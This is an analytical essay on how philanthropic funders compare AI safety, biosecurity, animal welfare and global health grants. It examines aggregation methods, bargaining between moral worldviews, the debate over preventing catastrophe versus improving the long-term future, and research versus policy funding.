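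2. They define a set of worldviews and give each a credence, which is a weight reflecting how plausible they find it. The credences add up to 100%.
3. They score every fund under every worldview.
4. They choose an aggregation method, which is a rule for turning the worldviews' different scores into one decision. The model uses it to allocate $2 million, lowers the scores of the funds that received money, and repeats until it has allocated the whole budget. With the assumed budget of $200 million, that takes 100 rounds.
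5. They repeat the fourth step with other aggregation methods and average the resulting budgets, giving more weight to the methods they trust more.

The last step averages the budget shares that each method assigns, instead of its scores. A share can't exceed 100%, so a method with a 10% weight can change a fund's final share by at most ten percentage points, however large its scores are. Rethink Priorities recommends giving no single method more than half the weight.

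The fund launched in May 2026 with 14 worldviews and nine aggregation methods. By November, its methodology described six methods. Rethink Priorities has also changed how it accounts for the effects of advanced AI on other causes. At launch, it cut its cost-effectiveness estimates for every fund outside AI safety by 40%. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities said the figure came from informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and from Davis's own judgement. Each fund now has its own multiplier, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make that fund's work more effective.

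Chris Leong, commenting on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, put the share for animal welfare at 46%, with the rest going to AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear policy and global health. He doubted that so much should go to animal charities when AI might soon change the world. Davis replied that raising the discount from 40% to 90% would send little more to AI safety and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear policy.

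In the fund's FAQ, Rethink Priorities lists three reasons not to give everything to AI safety: many AI projects are speculative, health charities help people now, and even slight risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours a more varied portfolio. The first reason is weak by itself, because expected value already includes the chance of failure. The budget is diverse because of the risk attitudes, the worldviews that ignore the far future, and the methods that combine them.

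### One set of scores, several budgets

The choice of aggregation method can determine where all the money goes. In its walkthrough, Rethink Priorities considers a donor with $10 million who gives 80% credence to a skeptical worldview and 20% to a risk-neutral one. The skeptical worldview favours GiveWell because it uses the percentile rule, while the risk-neutral one favours the biosecurity fund.

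If the donor splits the $10 million by credence in each worldview, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor instead maximises expected choiceworthiness, by averaging each fund's scores weighted by credence and picking the fund with the highest average, biosecurity gets all $10 million. Biosecurity's risk-neutral score is 1.12 × 10^31, and even a fifth of that is far more than GiveWell's score of about 20,000.

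Rethink Priorities says that the 80% credence on the skeptical side makes no practical difference when the donor averages scores. A high enough credence would, because the biosecurity fund scores −5.18 × 10^29 under the skeptical worldview. If the risk-neutral worldview has less than about 4.4% of the credence, the fund's average score is negative and all the money goes to GiveWell.

Averaging is much worse for the AI fund. The fund scores 1.1 × 10^30 under the risk-neutral worldview and −2.71 × 10^31 under the skeptical one, so its average is positive only if the donor has more than 96% credence in the risk-neutral worldview. Splitting the budget by credence doesn't help the fund either, because it doesn't have the highest score under either worldview. None of the walkthrough's example portfolios gives the AI fund any money, including one in which a risk-neutral donor divides $100 million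 between biosecurity and nuclear policy.

A common remedy for the problem with averaging is to normalise the scores, putting each worldview's scores on the same scale. Suppose the best fund under each worldview scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Under the skeptical worldview, GiveWell scores 1 and the AI fund 0. The biosecurity fund scores 0.98, because the AI fund's huge negative original score stretches the scale. Biosecurity's average is then 0.98 and GiveWell's is 0.8, so biosecurity still gets everything. If the donor removes the AI fund from the list, biosecurity's average falls to about 0.2 and GiveWell gets everything, even though the AI fund would not have received any money.

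### Bargaining between worldviews

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, doesn't need a common scale. It treats the worldviews as if each had a representative at a negotiation. For two worldviews with credences w₁ and w₂, it picks the budget with the highest value of

(gain under worldview 1)^w₁ × (gain under worldview 2)^w₂

Each gain is the improvement over a fallback, which is what happens if the representatives can't agree. Multiplying all the scores under one worldview by 10^27 multiplies the product of the gains by the same amount for every possible budget, so the best budget stays the same.

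The method can also find compromises that representatives would miss if each spent a separate budget. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence and different favourite funds. Each favourite scores 10 under its own worldview and 0 under the other, while a third fund scores 8 under both. If each representative spends half the money on their favourite, the result is worth 5 under each worldview, whereas putting all the money into the third fund is worth 8 under each.

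The choice of fallback can matter as much as a common scale would. If the fallback in the walkthrough's example is to spend nothing, any deal has to be better than nothing for the skeptical representative. Under the skeptical worldview, even a cent for biosecurity would do more harm than $10 million for GiveWell would do good, so GiveWell gets almost all the money. If the fallback is for each representative to spend a share of the money separately, the 80/20 split remains, because any change would make one of them worse off.

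The table compares these methods on the same $10 million budget. Rethink Priorities published the first two results, and the others follow from its fund scores if returns don't diminish within $10 million.

| Method | GiveWell | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Split by credence | 80% | 20% |
| Average the scores | 0% | 100% |
| Average the scores after scaling them from 0 to 1 | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with the AI fund off the list | 100% | 0% |
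| Nash bargaining, fallback of no spending | about 100% | about 0% |
| Nash bargaining, fallback of separate spending | 80% | 20% |

A moral parliament is a looser version of the same idea. Each worldview gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate over the budget. Like Nash bargaining, this needs no common unit of value, but it needs rules of procedure. With 80% of the seats, delegates for the skeptical worldview would win every simple majority vote. If a lottery weighted by seats settled failed negotiations, the other delegates would have a 20% chance of controlling all the money, which would give them bargaining power. Rethink Priorities says it favours bargaining methods such as Nash's because they stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

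Fixed budgets can also miss gains from trade over time. Suppose a health team and an AI safety team each have $10 million a year, which usually does one unit of good. This year the health team can find $20 million of grants that are ten times as good as usual, and next year the AI safety team will be able to do the same. With fixed budgets, each team achieves 11 units over the two years. If the AI safety team lends its budget this year and gets the health team's budget next year, each achieves 20. The trade works only if both teams can rely on the foundation to honour it, and if a year's delay does little harm to AI safety.

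### Funders that combine people's rankings

Other AI safety funders avoid a common value scale by combining the judgements of people instead of worldviews. *Closing the LTFF* describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with its allocation system, the S-process. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder chooses how much to defer to each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. For example, if funders giving $10 million, $5 million and $5 million all want to support a $400,000 project, they pay $200,000, $100,000 and $100,000.

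An evaluator might rank a research group's first $200,000 at the top of the list but place a campaign above the group's next $200,000. Only the order matters, so an evaluator who believes in the long value has no more influence over the money than one who believes in the short value. But the two evaluators may disagree about whether the quality grant belongs at the top or the bottom of the list, and the funder still has to decide whom to trust.

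This process doesn't guarantee variety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the 2025 round at 86%. It reports that earlier rounds gave more to areas such as nuclear risk and resilience to catastrophes, and attributes the change to advances in AI.

The S-process has distributed more than $100 million, and a new platform, Lightcone Commons, now uses it. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the platform is expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Its funders include Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving. Up to three-quarters of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money will go out mainly through this round, and the rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund.

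The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers explains that its track record mostly reflects these grantmakers' judgement, which is why a new team is not taking over the name. The manager also admits to sometimes avoiding unusual grants because they created legal work and risks for the parent organisation. A ranking of grants by expected value would not have shown the effect of these concerns.

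Longview Philanthropy judges projects mainly by how much they reduce catastrophic risk, but its standards also depend on who is paying. For a grant from its public Emerging Challenges Fund, a project also needs a convincing public explanation of how it will have an impact, and Longview considers whether the project would benefit from having many donors, for example to show its independence from AI companies (*Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, 2025). That fund, with 2,171 donors, accounted for $1.5 million of the more than $50 million Longview directed in 2025. Longview's private funds can support riskier or confidential projects. Its private AI fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Longview offers the fund's full report only to potential donors of more than $100,000 (*Frontier AI Fund*).

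Donors who can't judge the grantmakers themselves can rely on someone who does. Townsend's *Evaluation report* (2023) for Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, recommended Longview's public fund after a review that included the private reasoning behind some of its grants. That fund is now closing too. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only one, Longview's nuclear weapons fund, was ready for evaluation. Even if that fund passes, Giving What We Can doesn't expect to give it the whole balance for the last quarter of 2026, because its donors hold a range of worldviews and nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk.

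### Who sets the weights

Critics object that a few staff members choose the credences. In the launch discussion of the fund run by Rethink Priorities, Nick Laing argued that the research team's background was mostly in animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that even very good researchers could influence the result through many small subjective choices. Another commenter, Benton, gave consequentialism much less credence than the model's roughly 60%, and noted that the model left out Benton's preferred moral theory.

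Davis replied that no organisation in the field is unbiased, which is why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions. The project's leader had started out in global health research, and critics from each of the three cause areas had complained that the organisation favoured the others. Davis asked critics to object to particular inputs rather than to people's backgrounds. Laing answered that scrutiny of the team still mattered because nobody else was building a model that donors could compare with this one. Davis also said that the choice of aggregation methods was one of Davis's own inputs. In the walkthrough's example, that choice can change GiveWell's share of the budget from 0% to 100%.

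Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible as the one it publishes, but says that a range isn't enough to decide how to divide a donation. It also defends the cost of modelling, saying that a 0.001% improvement in how well hundreds of millions of dollars are spent could justify a million-dollar investment. That figure is far too low. On a budget of $200 million, a 0.001% improvement is worth $2,000, and a million-dollar model would need to improve the spending by 0.5% to cover its cost. Given how much the results of the methods in the table differ, a better model could plausibly achieve that improvement.

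A funder's labels can also make budgets arbitrary. If a foundation sets aside money for people alive today and spends all of it on health, it has assumed that AI safety does less for those people. That assumption is false for the research and campaign grants, even at the short value. Caring only about the present generation is not a reason to distrust such estimates, though the foundation might have other good reasons.

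## Which choices change the ranking of AI safety grants

A funder that splits its budget between worldviews still has to choose which grants to fund from each share. The table ranks the four example grants under the methods from earlier sections. It has no row for splitting a budget, because the funder would spend each worldview's share using one of the methods already in the table.

| Treatment | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
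|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis points per dollar | Campaign | Research | – | – |
| Risk-neutral, long value | Quality | Campaign | Research | Near-term |
| Risk-neutral, short value | Campaign | Research | Near-term | Quality |
| Cutoff at 1,000 years | Quality | Campaign | Research | Near-term |
| Percentile rule on actual outcomes | Near-term | Research and quality (zero) | – | Campaign (negative) |
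| Percentile rule on changes in risk, long value | Quality | Campaign | Research | Near-term |
| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Near-term | All others (zero) | – | – |
| Low ceiling (k = 10^12), long value | Campaign | Research | Near-term | Quality |
| High ceiling (k = 10^33), long value | Quality | Campaign | Research | Near-term |
| Log scale (k = 10^12), long value | Campaign | Research | Quality | Near-term |
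| Narrow skeptical prior, short value | Near-term | Campaign | Research | Quality |
| Harms multiplied by 5, long value | Quality | Research | Near-term | Campaign |
| Risk-weighted utility, short value | Near-term | Research | Quality | Campaign |
| Aversion to a bad world, short value | Campaign | Research | Near-term | Quality |

The cutoff row assumes that the better future begins in year 200. The skeptical prior is the lognormal one with a spread of 0.5, with the same error assumed for the campaign and research estimates.

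The campaign grant beats the research grant in ten of the fourteen rows, usually by exactly two to one. They tie at zero under the strict threshold. The campaign grant falls behind in the other three rows, where the method penalizes a backfire more than it rewards an equally large success. The quality grant's rank varies much more. It comes first in five rows and last in four, depending on how much weight the method gives to a future that is both distant and very large.

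### When the value of the future doesn't cancel

For two grants that lower the same risk and can't backfire, the value of the future makes no difference to the order. The treatment of value can change the order if the grants:

- affect different outcomes, as the research and quality grants do;
- differ in their chance of doing harm, like the campaign and research grants or Duffy's scenarios 6 and 8;
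- pay off at different times;
- work mainly in worlds with unusually large or small futures;
- fall on different sides of a cutoff, as when a threshold of 1 in 25,000 keeps the campaign's rescues and drops the research grant's.

Timing can change the ranking even when both grants reduce extinction risk. Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction 50 years from now by 2 in 100,000. At the long value, it is worth about twice as much as the research grant. At the short value, it is worth nothing, because that value includes only the first 40 years.

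The link between a grant's success and the value of the future is harder to notice. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, and if it survives, its future is worth 19% of the best one achievable. A badly run world has a 38% risk, and its future is worth 1% of the best if it survives. Averaged across the two worlds, a surviving future is worth 10% of the best. But someone who learns that a grant has prevented a catastrophe should be 95% sure that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the rescued future is only 1.9% of the best.

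Two more invented grants show how this can reverse a ranking. A broad grant removes one ten-thousandth of the risk in each world, which is 0.02 basis points in the well-run world and 0.38 in the badly run one. A narrow grant removes 0.1 basis points in the well-run world and none in the badly run one. The broad grant lowers risk four times as much on average (0.2 basis points against 0.05), but the narrow grant is worth 2.5 times as much because it lowers risk in the world with the better future.

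Forethought also describes a link in the opposite direction. If software can get far more out of each computer chip than people now expect, AI is more dangerous, but the best possible future is also larger, so preventing a takeover would tend to save an unusually good future. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger but calls the question debatable.

Grants against different causes of extinction can also save different amounts of value. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, another intelligent species might evolve in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Forethought thinks this is more likely than not. Suppose the chance is 60% and the new civilisation would be as good as ours. Preventing the pandemic then saves only 40% of the future's value, while preventing a takeover by an AI that keeps Earth for itself saves all of it. An AI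 grant would therefore be worth 2.5 times as much as a biosecurity grant that reduces extinction risk by the same number of basis points. At the short value, which counts only people alive now, the two grants would be worth the same.

### Preventing catastrophe or improving what follows

The main published dispute about grants that aim for different outcomes is whether to prioritize preventing extinction and AI takeover or improving the future if humanity avoids them. In August 2025, Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays written mostly by MacAskill, with Fin Moorhouse as co-author of two. *Better Futures* argues that improving the future deserves at least comparable priority.

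The argument uses a model with two factors:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A takeover by AI with worthless goals counts as a catastrophe even if some humans survive it.

Forethought suggests 80% for S and 10% for F as an illustration. In a discussion of the essays, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill adds that his own estimate of the risk is a little below 20%. With these figures, raising F by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising S by one point. Forethought prefers to compare removing the same proportion of each shortfall. Removing 1% of the gap between F and 100% adds 0.72 points of value, and removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe adds 0.02 points,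 a ratio of 36. In general, the ratio is

S × (1 − F) ÷ ((1 − S) × F)

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Scale of improving the future relative to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 |

The first four rows use Forethought's figures, and the last three extend the formula to people who are more pessimistic about survival. The two problems are equally large when S equals F. Greg Colbourn, who donates to campaigns for an AI moratorium, puts the risk that misaligned AI wipes out life on Earth this century at about 90% unless governments enforce one. That puts S at about 10%, so if F is also 10%, the two problems are about equally large on his estimate.

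The comparison depends on neglectedness and tractability as well as scale. Forethought guesses that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. If the true figures lie at opposite ends of those ranges, the result changes by a factor of ten in either direction. A tenfold reduction would reverse a lead of 1.9 but not a lead of 36.

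The model doesn't use life-years, so a best feasible future of 10^20 life-years gives the same answer as one of 10^40 if F is the same. If one grant raises the odds of survival and another raises the odds of moving from the expected future to the best one by the same amount, the second is (1 − F)/F times as valuable. When F is 10%, that ratio is 9, which is the quality grant's lead over the research grant at the long value. The quality grant would lose its lead over the campaign grant if F rose to a third, and over the research grant if F rose to a half.

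Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill used to put F below 1%, then raised it to nearly 10%, and later settled on 5% to 10%. For the example grants, this reduces the quality grant's lead over the research grant from more than 99 times to between 9 and 19 times. The change matters several times more than the difference between the research and campaign grants, but it doesn't affect which type of grant ranks first.

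### Linear and bounded value

F depends heavily on how value grows with resources. If twice as many happy lives are always twice as good, a future confined to one solar system achieves almost none of the possible value, but the same future might be close to the best possible if value has a ceiling.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate organised by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill tested the linear view of value with a future called "Common-sense Eutopia". In this future, a very large population lives extremely well, free of war and environmental damage, but never leaves the solar system and dies out with the Sun in about five billion years. Civilisation could reach about 10^22 stars, so on a linear view this future captures less than one part in 10^22 of the value available. A funder who holds that view should give up this future for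 a slightly better than 1-in-10^22 chance of an ideal society around every star, even if the alternative is extinction.

MacAskill finds that conclusion wild, and has doubts about linear views even when the odds are ordinary. A linear funder would trade Common-sense Eutopia for a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a version 20 times as good, because the gamble is worth twice as much on average. MacAskill also thinks that views with diminishing value have serious problems, and doesn't confidently endorse either kind of view. The ranking of the example grants depends on whether survival would already bring at least half of all possible value. Someone who expects survival to lead to Common-sense Eutopia, and thinks nothing could be more than twice as good, should rank the research grant at least as high as the quality grant.

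*Convergence and Compromise* explains why the two views also lead to different forecasts. People with different values might divide up the future by trading. Those with a bounded view need only a small share of the resources to get most of what they value, so other groups could satisfy them while giving up little. Those with a linear view want every resource put to their own preferred use, so a compromise leaves most of the value they care about unrealised.

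A ceiling doesn't guarantee a high F, though. Forethought warns that groups might extort one another by threatening to create things the others consider terrible, and might carry out some of the threats. If bad things weigh much more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent this way could cancel most of the future's value. If good and bad each have a ceiling, a rich enough civilisation might reach both and end up with a total of zero or less. A funder with bounded values could then have a strong reason to pay for preventing threats, which is work on the quality of the future.

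### Whether improvements would last

Several critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that anyone can use it. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions tend to fade. MacAskill replied that advanced AI could make institutions permanent, and that this kind of lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in.

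According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an effect would answer the objection if it could easily not have happened, it lasts about as long as civilisation does, and people can predict whether it makes the future better or worse. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that most attempts to steer the distant future would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and that nobody knows the odds. One reply was that powerful AI agents with stable goals could make the future predictable. Manheim answered that building such agents safely is the alignment problem, and that most people already classify work on it as preventing catastrophe.

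The ranking of the example grants depends on how likely the better future is to last. If that chance is 22%, and the better future is no better than the ordinary one if it doesn't last, the quality grant falls level with the campaign grant. At 11%, it falls level with the research grant. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance for a real project is above or below these figures.

Humanity's survival might not last either. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) shares Mogensen's intuition but concedes that saving humanity does little for the distant future if humanity dies out decades later. In a comment, Ben Millwood adds that if space settlement protected humanity from extinction, it might also preserve ideas and social structures for the same reasons.

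Replying to Hutchinson, MacAskill gave less than a 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He gave more than a 50% chance that an event by then would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation, or somewhat lower if the change has to be predictable. He thought humans would probably survive most AI takeovers, because keeping some of them alive would take an AI almost no resources, and that the AI would settle space anyway. AI safety would then mostly affect who guides the future. If an AI-led future would itself be valuable, a technical research project may save far less value than the research grant does in the example, and whether its benefit counts as survival or quality depends partly on how those terms are defined.

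jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, doubts that the distinction helps donors at all, because few projects predictably do one and not the other. Moorhouse makes a related point in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He says that the very long term is rarely what decides between Forethought's possible topics, since problems such as extreme concentration of power could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes. A funder using the short value could therefore support some of the same work, scoring it by its effect on people alive now.

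People who expect a catastrophe also have difficulty judging work on the quality of the future. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* considers someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival. For that person, such work would matter only in strange worlds, such as ones where terrorists have destroyed the data centres or a small group has seized power with AI. Those worlds are hard to reason about and differ greatly from one another, and the event that saved humanity might also undo what a grant had achieved. A grant that strengthens governments could help if governments had averted the disaster by acting wisely, but do harm if humanity had survived only because they blundered into a war that stopped AI development.

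These arguments have already affected some people's priorities. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who now works for Forethought, describes a dramatic change of mind after reading the series. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a meeting in February 2026, a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample, and found that they ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He also estimated that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on concentration of power.

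### Technical research or policy

Donors choosing between technical research and policy disagree about which one will work. They rarely mention the value of the future, because both approaches are supposed to lower the same risk.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) built a rough model in which an extra dollar for research makes the difference only if the true cost of solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be very near the amount spent, just as a vote matters only if the result is close. Dickens guessed that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that funders would spend about $1 billion.

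The answer depends on how uncertain the guesses about cost and spending are. Suppose the ratio of cost to spending is lognormal with a median of 100. If its standard deviation is one order of magnitude, an extra research dollar is about 1/7 as likely to be decisive as it would be with even odds of success. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, it is only about 1/3,000 as likely. No evidence could reliably distinguish between those two standard deviations.

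Dickens's inputs made policy about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs made policy more than 1,000 times as cost-effective, while near-even odds of solving alignment without government action made research the better option. Dickens had decided to fund policy before building the model, would have revised the inputs if the model had favored research, and would have changed the decision only if no reasonable inputs supported it. The model is therefore better evidence of what the choice depends on than of which option is better.

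*Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) keeps mostly the same priorities as before. It followed Dickens's landscape report for Rethink Priorities, which reviewed 77 organisations and found too little work on advocating and explaining specific policies. It also says that neither a pause in AI development nor more moderate regulation is likely to succeed, so the case for policy is only that its odds are less bad. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026) puts the risk of extinction at 25% or more on the present path and notes that AI companies invest about 100 times as much in making AI more capable as in aligning it.

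Other donors reach the same conclusion by looking at which groups already have money. An essay published under two titles, *Stop donating to AI safety research* and *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, recommends US advocacy groups that can lobby without limit over charities that do research. It cites more than $30 million for FAR.AI and a grant of about $36.6 million for Redwood Research, two technical safety research groups. Such large grants make it more likely that a small donor's money would only replace someone else's. They don't prove that the next research dollar achieves little, because a growing field may also have more good projects to fund.

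The essay recommends advocacy even though US donors can't deduct gifts to these groups from their taxable income. For a donor who pays 35% tax on the last dollar earned, a deductible gift of $100 costs $65, so advocacy has to be about 1.54 times as cost-effective as a deductible gift to break even. After this adjustment, the campaign grant would be 1.3 times as cost-effective as the research grant, down from twice. Raising the campaign's chance of backfire from 50% to 53% would then eliminate its lead.

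Policy groups also differ in their room for more funding. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that Encode, which lobbies for AI safety laws, had received a fairly large grant, so another donation might achieve less there, and that it was unclear what more money would fund at the Future of Life Institute's lobbying arm. Some opportunities get little scrutiny. According to *My working group on the best donation opportunities*, existing evaluators move slowly and mostly avoid politics, and they never recommend donations to candidates, partly because of legal limits. Evaluators who cover a wide range of groups have little time for each. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2025) says he had to rely substantially on rules of thumb when judging applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

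### Which inputs move rankings most

The next table changes one input at a time. The policy rows come from Dickens's model, and the others use the example grants.

| Input changed | Comparison | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future, from short to long | Campaign to research | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the future, from short to long | Quality to research | 0 | 9 |
| Ordinary future's share of the best one, from 10% to 50% | Quality to research | 9 | 1 |
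| Chance that the better future lasts, from 100% to 10% | Quality to research | 9 | 0.9 |
| Campaign's chance of backfire, from 50% to 60% | Campaign to research | 2 | 0.4 |
| More pessimistic inputs about alignment | Policy to research | 3 | Over 1,000 |
| Near-even odds of alignment without government action | Policy to research | 3 | Below 1 |

The ranking of research grants against policy grants depends far more on their chances of success than on the value assigned to the future. The treatment of value matters as much as any other choice when comparing grants that aim to make survival more likely with grants that aim to improve the quality of the future. In that comparison, the ranking depends on the ratio between the value of an ordinary future and the value of the best one.

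Tractability probably varies less than these figures suggest. Forethought argues that if returns are logarithmic, problems that seem solvable at all usually differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. A problem ten times easier than average would be nearly solved if the effort spent on it doubled, and problems that easy don't stay neglected for long. A hundredfold difference could still reverse most of the comparisons in the table.

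Timelines affect the value of every grant that takes years to produce results. In August 2025, Forethought wrote that its neglected topics look comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away. Suppose the quality grant needs five years to have any effect, and a funder thinks there is only a 20% chance of having that long. The grant then falls from 9 times the value of the research grant to 1.8 times, just behind the campaign grant if the campaign works in time. Short timelines also reduce the value of technical research that needs years of preparation.

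Policy advocates must choose between drafting a law quickly and drafting it carefully. Dickens favours quick, blunt rules because AI might arrive before more precise ones are ready. If the delay raised the risk of extinction by even one percentage point, Dickens thinks the economic harm from blunt rules would be less serious than the delay. A funder that expects AI to arrive later, or expects a lower risk of extinction, could reasonably pay for careful drafting, however much it values the future.
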